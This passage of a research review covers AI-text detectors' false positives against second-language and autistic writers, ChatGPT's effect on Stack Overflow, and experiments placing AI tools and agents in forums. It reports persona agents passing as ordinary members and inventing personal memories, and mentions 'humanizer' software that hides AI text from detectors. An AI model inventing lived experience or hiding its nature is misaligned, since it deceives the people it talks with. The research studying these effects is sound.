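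Fans of Korean pop groups post a lot of repetitive material under pseudonyms, yet Botometer users rarely checked their accounts. Elmas suggests that people respond more to what an account advocates than to how automated it looks, which would fit the use of "bot" as an insult in political arguments. But these users were mostly English speakers, who may not have come across many Korean pop fans.

Checked accounts later stopped tweeting slightly more often. Elmas looked for them in a 1% sample of all tweets from 14 to 104 days after the first check, and 17.1% never reappeared, compared with 14.3% of accounts that had not yet been checked but later would be. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts overall.

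None of this shows that suspicion made people leave. Account holders couldn't see the checks, so a check alone can't have discouraged anyone. The behavior that prompted a stranger to check an account, such as a burst of cryptocurrency promotion, could also have led the platform to suspend the account or the owner to abandon it. Accounts with higher bot scores disappeared more often, which fits that explanation. An account missing from a 1% sample may also still be posting. The comparison group included only accounts that were checked at least 120 days later. Most of them were presumably still active then, so they would seem to last longer than other accounts even if checking had no effect. Elmas also says that the associations don't establish a cause.

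### How people and detectors judge a text

Most people are bad at spotting AI content. Elmas's *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) describes an online game in which 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgments of images and did only slightly better than chance. Practice seems to help with text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports a test in which five people who used language models every day made one error on 300 non-fiction articles. But an article gives a reader much more evidence than a two-line comment.

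AI detectors are programs that estimate whether an AI wrote a text. Many of the older ones rely on perplexity, a measure of how hard each next word is for a language model to predict. AI text tends to be easy to predict, so these detectors flag text with low perplexity. Other detectors learn the difference from examples of human and AI writing. With both kinds, a stricter cut-off score lowers the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, but lets more AI text through.

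Detectors that rely on perplexity can wrongly flag people writing in a second language, who tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students wrote for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays.

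The researchers then tested whether word choice was responsible. They had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with vocabulary closer to a native speaker's, and the false-positive rate fell to 12%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. This is good evidence that simple wording triggered those detectors, but the samples were small and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already old.

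### Are newer detectors still biased?

The best detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4, a commercial detector, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any scientific abstract from 2013 to 2015. These tests show that a detector can be very accurate on human text in general, but they don't give separate rates for second-language writers.

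Free AI detectors differ widely in how often they flag human writing as AI-generated. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts from a professional editing service, all written by non-native English writers before ChatGPT. The false-positive rate ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how highly a model ranks each word. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%. A 0% rate alone doesn't show that a detector works, since one that never flagged anything would also score 0%.

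Park and colleagues also compared the manuscripts with versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. Editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's to 31.6%. No single style therefore keeps a writer safe from false positives. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show how much false-positive rates differ between native and non-native writers.

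Other work suggests that a gap remains. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 test in which sixteen systems labelled essays by English learners as AI more often. A review of medical education, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), found that across six experiments detectors wrongly flagged a median of 55.7% of texts by non-native speakers and 3.2% of those by native speakers. But *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that carefully built detectors aren't necessarily biased. The 2023 figure of 61% is probably badly out of date for the best commercial detectors, but it could still be accurate for a free one that a moderator finds with a web search. All detectors do worse on short texts, and most forum comments are short.

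Advice to second-language writers has also had to change. In 2023, they were less likely to be flagged if they used ChatGPT to improve their vocabulary. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that after a light AI edit of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Detectors arguably should flag AI-edited text, but many communities allow help with grammar and ban only AI-written posts, so a member who followed the rules could still be accused. People who set out to deceive can avoid detection more easily. When the researchers ran AI rewrites through a "humanizer," software that disguises AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%.

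### Autistic writers and other groups

Autistic people have often described being falsely accused of using AI. One professor, for instance, had to deny using it to write emails. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from 13 subreddits for autistic people and the rest from 12 general subreddits with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism subreddits and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were flagged more often, so the researchers repeated the test with every post cut to 300 words and got rates of 1.7% and 1.2%.

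The difference is small, and the detector used is obsolete. Some of the posts may have been AI-written, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic. Low perplexity, the usual explanation, doesn't account for the difference, because the posts from the autism subreddits had slightly higher perplexity. Human judgment may be the bigger problem. Diagnostic manuals describe some autistic people's language as formal, repetitive or pedantic, and moderators look for much the same traits to identify AI text. No experiment in Chambers and Kelley's paper tests whether moderators mistake autistic people's writing for AI text.

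Evidence for other groups comes mostly from outside forums. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. In publishing, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that writers have lost book deals and jobs over suspected AI use, and that suspicion has disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors. New writers are also at greater risk because they don't yet have a recognizable style. Newcomers to a forum have the same disadvantage, since moderators who check a poster's history for sudden changes will find little to compare.

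### How a small error rate adds up

In a hypothetical forum, native speakers wrote 1,500 posts and second-language writers wrote 300, all without AI. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the native speakers' posts and 5% of the second-language writers' posts, each group receives 15 false accusations. Second-language writers then receive half of the false accusations, although they wrote a sixth of the posts. The 5% rate is well below some of the rates above.

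A moderator could easily miss the problem because the detector is wrong about 30 posts in 1,800, or 1.7%, which sounds tolerable. The moderator would have to know who the second-language writers are to see that their error rate is different, and most forums don't record that.

False flags also accumulate for regular members. If each member writes twenty posts and the errors fall at random, a native speaker has an 18% chance of at least one false flag and a second-language writer has a 64% chance. Real errors probably aren't random, because a person's style stays much the same from post to post. Fewer people would then be flagged, but they would be flagged repeatedly, and moderators might take the repetition as proof of AI use.

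The share of accusations that are false also depends on the number of AI posts. Suppose the forum also receives 60 AI posts and the detector catches 45. It then flags 75 posts, including 30 written by humans, so 40% of the accusations are false. If nearly everyone follows the rules, a detector can be right about almost every post and still be wrong about many of those it flags. At Pangram 4's false positive rate on old web pages, about one in 10,000, the forum would probably see no false accusations, though forum comments are shorter and harder to judge than web pages.

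### Why moderators act on imperfect signs

A forum that removes only proven AI text will remove very little, so moderators have to act without certainty. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimated the share of machine-generated text in a selection of popular subreddits and traced all of it to 2% of active users. Where use is that concentrated, moderators could deal with much of the problem by investigating a few accounts, without putting every member under suspicion. The detector probably missed some AI text, so the real number of users is likely higher.

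Several people's suspicions are also better evidence than one person's. In the Botometer logs, the median bot score was 0.34 for accounts checked once and 0.62 for those checked 50 or more times. Elmas found a similar benefit on r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where members examine suspected AI images and videos together and can respond to one another's reasoning. A crowd can still be wrong when its members share a prejudice. Among Twitter accounts that many people checked, those that mostly argued with others tended to score lower than other kinds, so people may often have been checking humans who annoyed them.

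Removing posts on suspicion can cause problems even when moderators mean well. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang et al., 2026) describes users of question-and-answer sites who complained that moderators had wrongly deleted their answers, and a 2023 moderator strike over unclear AI policies. The researchers also surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11. They suspect that the most active members favor stricter rules and labels, while occasional visitors would rather let AI and human answers compete. If so, the people who set a forum's rules may be more willing than occasional visitors to accept false accusations.

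Moderators interviewed in 2023 often watched an account or talked to its owner before accusing anyone of using AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure called AI duidu, which some communities that commission digital art use to settle such disputes. A suspected artist may have to draw live, and artists keep sketches, project files and recordings in case they are accused. Innocent artists can clear their names this way, but it creates extra work for everyone who might be accused. Writers have less evidence to offer, since few people save drafts of a forum comment.

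## Does AI bring people into discussion or draw them away?

Someone tired of suspicion, strict moderators or downvotes can now ask a chatbot their question in private. Researchers call this substitution, and if enough people do it, a forum loses its questions and then the people who came to answer them. AI can also draw people in, for example by helping a hesitant member write a comment or by replying to a post that everyone else has ignored. The best evidence of substitution comes from Stack Overflow, while the evidence about AI inside discussions comes mostly from short experiments.

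### How much of Stack Overflow's decline did ChatGPT cause?

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, found that weekly posts on Stack Overflow were already declining steadily before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. In the six months after the release, they fell to about 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace.

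A simple before-and-after comparison would count every change in those six months as ChatGPT's effect, including the decline already under way. A method called difference-in-differences corrects for this by using a comparison site that ChatGPT should have affected less. Researchers subtract the change on that site from the change on Stack Overflow. If posts fell by 30% on Stack Overflow and by 10% on the comparison site over the same months (invented numbers), the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be a drop of 20 percentage points, because whatever caused the 10% drop probably affected both sites. The method assumes that posts on the two sites would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether they followed the same trend before its release.

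Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, chosen because ChatGPT is officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled poorly. All four had followed a similar path to Stack Overflow during 2022. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites, and by the end the gap was about 25%.

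The real effect was probably larger, because the comparison sites may also have lost posts to ChatGPT. Some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions on it, and some mathematics students must have tried it too. Current models are very good at mathematics, so anyone repeating the study today would need different comparison sites.

The lost posts included good ones as well as bad ones. Readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, and beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts. Posting fell most for widely used programming languages such as Python and JavaScript, where ChatGPT had the most text to learn from.

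In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics fell markedly after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. They estimated the effect on visits by combining traffic figures from other popular websites, weighted so that the total closely tracked Stack Overflow's traffic before the release. Afterward, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than this combination predicted, a loss of about 12%.

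The two papers differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average account asking a question was older after the release, and they infer that newcomers were the most likely to leave. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped users by how many posts they had written, and counted answers as well as questions. Someone who joined five years ago and has posted twice is established by account age but inexperienced by post count, so both papers can be right.

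### Did Reddit's programming forums hold up?

Burtch and colleagues repeated the analysis on subreddits about the same programming topics and found no detectable drop in posts. They attribute this to social ties. Reddit's programming forums are more sociable than Stack Overflow, and chatbots can replace answers more easily than social contact.

The study covers only the early period of ChatGPT's use, since its data end in March 2023, less than four months after the release. Reddit and Stack Overflow also differ in more than sociability, and the study didn't measure how close the members of each subreddit were. A later study of Reddit, cited in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026), complicates the explanation. Newcomers posted more in subreddits about factual topics after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because it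 helped them write. Experts posted less in some subreddits with many loyal members, where social ties should have protected participation best.

People report using chatbots and forums for different things. Respondents to the survey by Pang and colleagues used AI for convenience but still asked a community when a question was complex or ambiguous, or when trust mattered. The researchers recruited many of them through Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so they probably reached few people who had given up on forums.

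### Who still asks and who still answers?

Kim and colleagues compared how different kinds of Stack Overflow users behaved in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They sorted 926,739 users by their activity before the release. Users with at least ten posts were "consumers" if at least 80% of those posts were questions and "producers" if at least 80% were answers. About 95% of users had posted too little to classify, so the study's main results concern a small, active minority.

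Consumers asked fewer questions after the release, and those still active answered more. Their weekly average, initially about 1.1 answers per person, jumped by 0.18. Producers asked about as many questions as before but gave fewer answers. Their average, initially about 3.8, immediately fell by about 0.22.

The follow-up figures suggest that ChatGPT did not turn question-askers into helpers. Among consumers, 7,308 answered at least one question in the year before the release, but only 3,413 did in the year after. For the 2,802 who answered in both years, the average stayed almost the same. The overall average rose largely because people who rarely answered stopped altogether. Only 611 consumers started answering for the first time, though they answered more often than those who had stopped.

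Kim and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answer 54,575 of the site's questions, and compared its answers with the human ones. After ChatGPT's release, consumers' answers became slightly more like the model's, while producers' barely changed. The share of answers that askers accepted fell by about two percentage points for consumers and rose by about two for producers. Some consumers may have been pasting in ChatGPT's answers, which were often wrong at the time. But similar wording is weak evidence of copying, because two correct answers to a programming question tend to use the same terms.

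The study has no comparison site. It extends each group's earlier trend and treats any departure from it as a change, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effects from those of anything else that happened at the same time. Stack Overflow, for example, banned AI answers five days after ChatGPT's release.

Another study suggests that experts have continued to leave. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. That could do more damage than losing the same number of beginners, because each regular answerer helps many people.

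### The latest figures

Stack Overflow now gets about as many new questions in a month as it got in a few hours in 2022. The figures below come from the site's public database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
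| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database leaves out deleted questions, and older months have had longer to lose them, so the true decline is probably a little steeper. Counts also vary with the date and method of counting. Pang and colleagues, for example, give 25,566 for December 2024. These differences don't change the overall picture of a 99% fall since ChatGPT's release.

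The difference-in-differences studies cover only the first few months of that decline, so they can't show how much of the rest AI caused, though it very likely caused a large part. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Many of these tools are now built into the program where developers write code, so a developer may fix a problem without ever phrasing it as a question.

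Monthly questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by nearly half between 2014 and ChatGPT's release. One explanation, given in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), is that moderation became strict from 2014 and nearly half of new users had their questions closed or downvoted. If so, ChatGPT gave people the site had treated badly an easy alternative. The decline may also reinforce itself, since experts have little reason to visit a site with about 32 new questions a day, and unanswered questions discourage people from asking more.

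The company rejects the idea that the site is dying. In October 2026 its head of community argued that the site's knowledge is still there and that people have changed how they reach it, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That is fair for the archive of more than 24 million questions, which chatbots learned from and people can still read. But the archive can't cover software that doesn't exist yet, and someone who solves a new problem in a private chat leaves no public answer for others to find.

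Wikipedia has lost readers too, though far fewer. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. The fall became visible only after the Foundation improved its method of filtering out bots that pose as people. The Foundation blamed generative AI, social media and especially search engines that answer questions on the results page. Comparing one year with the next doesn't show how much each contributed. A study cited by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence of AI's role, since it found that views and edits fell more for articles whose content overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers. Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, so a lasting fall in visits could eventually mean fewer editors, but page views alone don't show whether that has begun.

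### AI writing tools in small groups

Researchers need to control who has AI to find out how it affects a discussion. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a small Reddit-like forum and recruited 680 Americans chosen to resemble the national population. Groups of five held three ten-minute discussions, on cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Each discussion began with comments from a real Reddit thread.

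Some groups had no AI. Everyone in each of the other groups had the same one of four tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- a chat window, where people could ask an assistant anything;
- reply suggestions, which offered three ready-made comments that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral;
- feedback on a draft comment;
- conversation starters, which gave ideas for opening a discussion about a particular post.

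People wrote longer comments with every tool. Comments averaged about 29 words with the chat window, compared with 19 without AI. Only 13% to 16% of comments in the chat groups directly overlapped with the assistant's text, so most people didn't simply paste in what it wrote.

Comments can get longer without more people taking part. The researchers measured how evenly members contributed with a score that is 1 when everyone posts equally often and falls towards 0 as one person takes over. For example, if one person in a group of five writes six comments and the others write one each, the score is about 0.76. Conversation starters were the only tool that clearly made participation more even, and the only one that made a comment significantly more likely to get a reply. This may be because quiet people often struggle to begin, and the most popular starters were questions, which invite an answer.

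Readers were less pleased, and dislikes rose with all four tools. People with the chat window or conversation starters found other members' comments less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did. These two groups, and people with the feedback tool, also gave lower ratings to the replies they received. Readers responded best to reply suggestions, which drew more "love" reactions and slightly better-rated replies but didn't make participation more even. No tool was clearly better for both writers and readers.

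Most people who had a tool nevertheless said they could imagine using it on a real site, with average ratings of 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5. This could make the problem hard for a platform to notice, because people decide whether to use a tool by how much it helps them write, while the generic comments make the thread worse for everyone else. A company that counts comments would also judge the tool a success.

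Møller and colleagues also report that AI lowered the quality of later conversation in a thread, even among people who weren't using it. This spillover is plausible, because a bland comment gives the next person little to respond to. But it is less certain than the rise in dislikes. The main results compare whole groups, and everyone in a group with AI had the same tool, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of reading AI-assisted comments from the effect of writing them.

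The setting was also artificial. The participants were strangers paid to take part, and each used the tool for half an hour in January 2025. With longer use, people might get better at using it or get sick of reading its output.

### AI agents that join the conversation

AI can also take part in a discussion as an extra member. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports a four-day experiment in November 2026 with 221 students from a marketing course at an American university. The students discussed Thanksgiving memories under invented names for extra credit. Of the nine threads, three had no AI, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with personas, which are profiles of a kind of Reddit user that include an age group, a gender, a writing style and sample comments by real people. After every two human comments, the system chose one of the thread's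 four agents and gave it a chance to reply. The agents looked like any other member, though the researchers had told all the students beforehand that AI might take part.

Without AI, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% with generic agents and 21% with personas. This drop is close to what the researchers built the agents to produce, because a reply from an agent counted as a reply. Students replied to one another about as often in the persona threads as in those without AI, writing an average of 0.50 and 0.48 replies. They wrote only 0.35 in the generic threads, where some of their attention seems to have gone to the agents.

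The agents didn't clearly increase posting either. Students wrote about two comments each in all three conditions, and between 55% and 58% posted a second time. Those who got a reply within five minutes usually posted again, and only agents replied that fast. The researchers conclude that quick replies keep people in the discussion, but someone who stays online longer is more likely both to see a quick reply and to comment again. If quick replies had a strong effect of their own, more students should have posted twice in the threads with AI.

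The more surprising result is that students' posts were more varied in threads with AI agents. The researchers scored how alike the students' posts in a thread were in meaning, with 1 for identical posts. The average was 0.40 without AI, 0.30 with generic agents and 0.31 with agents that had personas. Students in the threads without AI kept writing about football and "Friendsgiving" (a Thanksgiving meal with friends), while the others also wrote about games, films and other holidays. One likely reason is that the agents asked a lot of questions, which drew out more particular stories. When a student described the family dog eating the holiday meal, a generic agent asked whether there had been enough left to salvage dinner, and the student came back to continue the story.

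This result is promising but fragile. There were only three threads of each kind, so one lively early comment could shift the average. Thanksgiving is also a friendly, low-stakes topic, and the researchers say the effects may differ in heated discussions.

Students with generic agents felt more "heard" than those without AI (5.1 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but students with persona agents didn't. This may be because generic agents asked about the other person's story, while persona agents told stories of their own. Words such as "I" or "my" appeared in 94% of persona agents' comments, compared with 7% for generic agents. The persona agents' Thanksgiving memories were invented, like GPT-4's stories of withdrawal in the study of recovery forums.

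The students couldn't tell which threads had AI. In the threads without any, 61% still thought someone was an AI, about the same share as in the threads with AI. Telling people that AI may be present is honest, but it may be enough to make them suspect each other.

### When AI agents talk only to each other

Before the experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues tested their agents in a simulation. They took 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT, on technology, gaming, entertainment and relationships, and had GPT-5.2 continue each one with 15 comments. In some runs the agents saw only the original post, and in others they first saw up to 25 human comments. The researchers then compared the generated comments with what people had written.

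The AI discussions were more civil. The average toxicity score was 0.108 for human comments and between 0.028 and 0.035 for AI comments, and showing the agents more human comments barely narrowed the gap. The AI comments were also much more alike. The average similarity between comments was 0.541 for generic agents and 0.458 for agents with personas, compared with 0.225 for people. Personas made the comments more human in style than in substance. They brought comments to about human length, from more than twice that for generic agents.

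Real discussions on Moltbook, a social site where AI agents write all the posts, followed a similar pattern. The comments were even less toxic than the simulated ones, and their similarity score of 0.321 fell between those of the simulation and real Reddit. The agents run on a variety of models, which may explain why their comments were more varied than those from copies of a single model. The agents also often turned discussions of other topics into discussions of AI.

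The researchers also tried adding personas from groups that these forums usually lack. Women wrote only about 3% of the comments in the original technology discussions, so one version of the system chose a female persona 80% of the time in those threads. It used the same rate for people over 35 in entertainment threads and for women in gaming threads, and it made most personas in relationship threads introverts. These changes did not make the discussions more varied overall, as the similarity score was 0.459, almost the same as before.

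The topics did shift, most clearly in technology, where 53% of those raised by the adjusted mix of agents matched nothing in the human threads or the ordinary persona runs. The equivalent figure for the ordinary personas was 44%. The new topics included ease of use, unnoticed maintenance work, job losses and caring for relatives. Women in the original data had raised some of these concerns too, but a model told to write as a woman may also exaggerate what it associates with women. The simulation shows which topics a platform could add, but not whether the women who stay away would have raised them or whether seeing them would persuade any of them to join.

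AI text is less varied than human text, yet the students' own posts became more varied when AI joined in. These findings are compatible because the first is about the AI's writing and the second is about the students'. An agent can write dull posts and still prompt interesting ones from other people.

### An AI agent on a counseling site

The best evidence from a live site comes from a mental-health platform in China with about 42,000 licensed counselors. Counselors answer patients' posts in public for free and also sell private consultations. In February 2023 the platform added an AI agent that replied to patients in one public section, Thoughts, but not in another, Answers. In *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities*, Zhang, Zheng and Yan (2026) compared activity there with the same weeks of the previous year and with a rival platform that had no AI.

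Compared with the previous year, patients' posts in Thoughts roughly doubled after the launch, while their posts in Answers fell by almost two-thirds. The researchers attribute part of the growth to patients moving from one section to the other. That move could explain nearly all of the growth, because Answers received slightly more posts than Thoughts on average over the two years. In that case, patients moved to where they would get a quick reply, and the platform gained few new posts overall.

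Counselors replied more often in Thoughts. The increase was statistically reliable but tiny, partly because the average counselor replied there only about once every thirteen weeks. Their replies were as long as before but received fewer likes. The agent wrote nearly 100 times as many replies as the average counselor, so any one human reply was easier to miss.

Although the average rose slightly, counselors who had helped in public but earned nothing from consultations withdrew. Those who had sold consultations without posting in public began to post more. The researchers suggest that AI makes being thanked less rewarding and increases the need to advertise.

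That explanation may be right, but the way the researchers chose the groups could also produce some of the same pattern. They picked the unpaid helpers because they had been active in the forum before the launch, and very active people often become less active over time. They picked the paid counselors partly because they had posted nothing there, so their activity could not fall. Comparing with the previous year doesn't fully solve this.

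The answer matters because most online communities have only unpaid helpers, with no paid counselors to replace them if they leave. If those helpers keep posting because people thank them, an agent that answers everyone first could slowly drive them away.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether people were free to leave. Stack Overflow's visitors choose every day whether to come, and most have stopped asking questions. Møller and colleagues paid their participants to take part, and the students had to post at least once to finish the study. An experiment like that can show how AI affects a conversation once people have joined, but it can't detect people who would have asked a chatbot instead of joining. A falling count of questions shows that people have left, but not whether the remaining conversations are better.

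The AI was also in a different place. A private chatbot removes the reason to post by answering the person's question, while an agent in the thread can act only after people post. Thanksgiving stories are also a poor test of whether chatbots replace posting, because people sharing them aren't looking for an answer. A printer repair forum is much more vulnerable to losing posts this way.

Zhang and colleagues also show why the length of a study matters. Likes on counselors' replies fell almost as soon as the agent arrived, but the counselors took about seven weeks to start posting noticeably more. A half-hour or four-day experiment would have ended before that increase. Short studies may also miss harm, for example if unpaid helpers put up with being ignored for a few months before they leave.

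"Participation" also covers several things that can change independently. With conversation starters, group members shared the talking more evenly, but a forum that had shrunk from 5,000 people to five could score just as well on that measure. Among the students, more people got replies, but the number who posted again did not rise. If a forum lost most of its questions to private chatbots and then added an agent that answered all the rest, its share of unanswered posts would be the lowest in its history.

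A more direct test would be to add AI agents to randomly chosen live communities, leave others unchanged, and count how many different people were still posting in each a year later. Members would have to consent, and only replies from humans could be counted.

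## Does AI help calm arguments or inflame them?

A member in the middle of an argument can ask a chatbot for a kinder reply, a sharper one, or a private opinion on who is right. Moderators can use AI to find threads that are about to turn into fights. In experiments, AI that prompts people to acknowledge each other has made arguments slightly friendlier, while AI that takes one person's side has made that person less willing to apologize. Most of these experiments were short and involved strangers.

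### How polite threads turn into fights

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied how discussions derail on Wikipedia's talk pages. They used a toxicity classifier and then three human readers, who all had to agree, to find discussions that began politely but ended in a personal attack. They paired each one with a discussion on the same talk page that stayed civil, as close in time as possible, for a total of 1,270 discussions. Because people fight more about politics and religion, a comparison without this pairing might have shown only differences in topic.

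Threads that later derailed were more likely to open with a direct question or a sentence beginning with "you." Those that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks, a proposal to work together or a hedge such as "it seems." In the first reply, sentences beginning with "you" were also linked to derailment, and sentences beginning with "I" or "we" were linked to staying civil.

In one discussion about the Dyatlov Pass incident, a Soviet hiking disaster, an editor demanded to know why the article left something out, and another asked sarcastically whether it should therefore cite a bad source. The discussion ended in insults. In another discussion about the incident, an editor wondered whether a newspaper was reliable and proposed looking for better sources. The reply answered the question, and the discussion stayed civil.

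When the person who later made the attack had started the thread, the person who replied also used "you" unusually often, perhaps to push back. A tool that looks for such language could therefore flag the person about to be attacked.

These signs are weak predictors. A model that used them to pick which of two conversations would derail, based on their opening exchanges, was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the toxicity classifier's scores raised this to 64.9%. Human volunteers were right 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. Some threads that looked certain to derail did not, because a participant stayed level-headed or apologized.

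The study also can't show that blunt wording causes fights. An editor who opens with "you" may already be angry, and softer wording might only delay the attack. Experiments that change the wording are a better test.

### Spotting a fight as it develops

A working tool would have to decide after every comment whether to raise an alarm or wait, without knowing whether or when an attack was coming. It could not compare two threads side by side. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, studied this problem using discussions from r/changemyview, counting a thread as derailed if moderators had marked a comment as rude or hostile.

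The researchers started with the best existing model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained for the task. After each comment, it estimates the chance of an attack and flags the thread as soon as the estimate passes a fixed cut-off. It flagged 76.1% of the threads that derailed, but also 34.3% of those that didn't.

The researchers then had nine volunteers do the same job as a game, reading 84 threads one comment at a time. By the second round, the volunteers wrongly flagged only 15.6% of the calm threads, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample. They also missed more derailments than the model did, catching 55.6%. On average, the volunteers raised alarms at moments the model rated as less risky than those at which it raised its own, so they weren't simply more reluctant to raise alarms. They seem to have recognized which tense moments would pass. The model's estimate of the risk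 fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers' alarms.

Kim and colleagues tested a system that can wait before predicting that a thread will derail. At each tense moment, a language model wrote ten possible next replies. If more than seven looked calm, the system waited for the real next comment before making a prediction. False alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of calm threads and overall accuracy stayed at 70.9%, but the system caught fewer derailments (68.4%). Waiting at random missed about as many derailments and cut false alarms by only about half as much, so the generated replies did help the system choose when to wait.

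When the system had kept its alarm at these moments, the real replies more often contained phrases such as "people like you" or "you sound like." When it had waited, people more often clarified what a word meant or expressed disagreement with "I would argue that."

### Why most early warnings would be wrong

Half the threads in the test data ended in an attack. On a real forum the share is usually much lower, which makes a warning less reliable. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 threads will derail, and a tool flags 40 of them along with 190 of the 950 calm ones. It judges 800 threads (80%) correctly, but only 40 of its 230 warnings (17%) are right. AI detectors have the same problem on forums where few people use AI.

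These invented figures are more favorable than the real ones. On the same 1,000 threads, the original model's error rates would produce about 364 warnings, of which 10% would be correct. The share would be 12% for the system that waits longer before warning, and only 16% for the volunteers, even with their low false-alarm rate.

Whether this matters depends on what moderators do with a warning. Locking every flagged thread would silence 190 civil discussions to prevent 40 fights. Moderators who read only the flagged threads would read 230 instead of 1,000 and still find four-fifths of the fights. A private reminder to stay polite does little harm once, but people who keep getting reminders in friendly discussions will probably learn to ignore them. In an earlier study cited by Kim and colleagues, 62% of users of such a system said false alarms were a common problem.

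In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) interviewed Wikipedia moderators and found that they already step into discussions early to keep them on track, with little technical support. They then built a prototype tool to help with this and asked moderators for their reactions. The researchers acknowledge the risk of censorship, since someone could use such a tool to shut down a discussion or blame its participants for an attack that hasn't happened. But they argue that waiting also does harm, because the target has usually read an attack by the time moderators remove it.

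Given this arithmetic, moderators could respect both concerns by using predictions to decide where to look, but never whom to punish. Their attention could still fall unevenly. Kim and colleagues warn that interventions may suppress minority viewpoints. For instance, a member who confronts someone over a slur is likely to ask a blunt question and say "you," which are two of the warning signs from Wikipedia. Nobody has yet tested whether forecasting tools flag such members more often.

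### Rewording a message before it goes out

In the best-known experiment on using AI to calm arguments, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*) recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. The experiment ran in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. In some pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. At every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could choose an alternative, edit it or send the original.

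People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, which changed the tone of their messages but not the subject. Afterwards, the partners of people who had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher, mainly because they felt more understood and respected. Their willingness to respect political opponents in general was also about 2.5 points higher, or about 6 points higher when the other person had received all four suggestions. Neither side changed its views on guns any more than people who chatted without AI.

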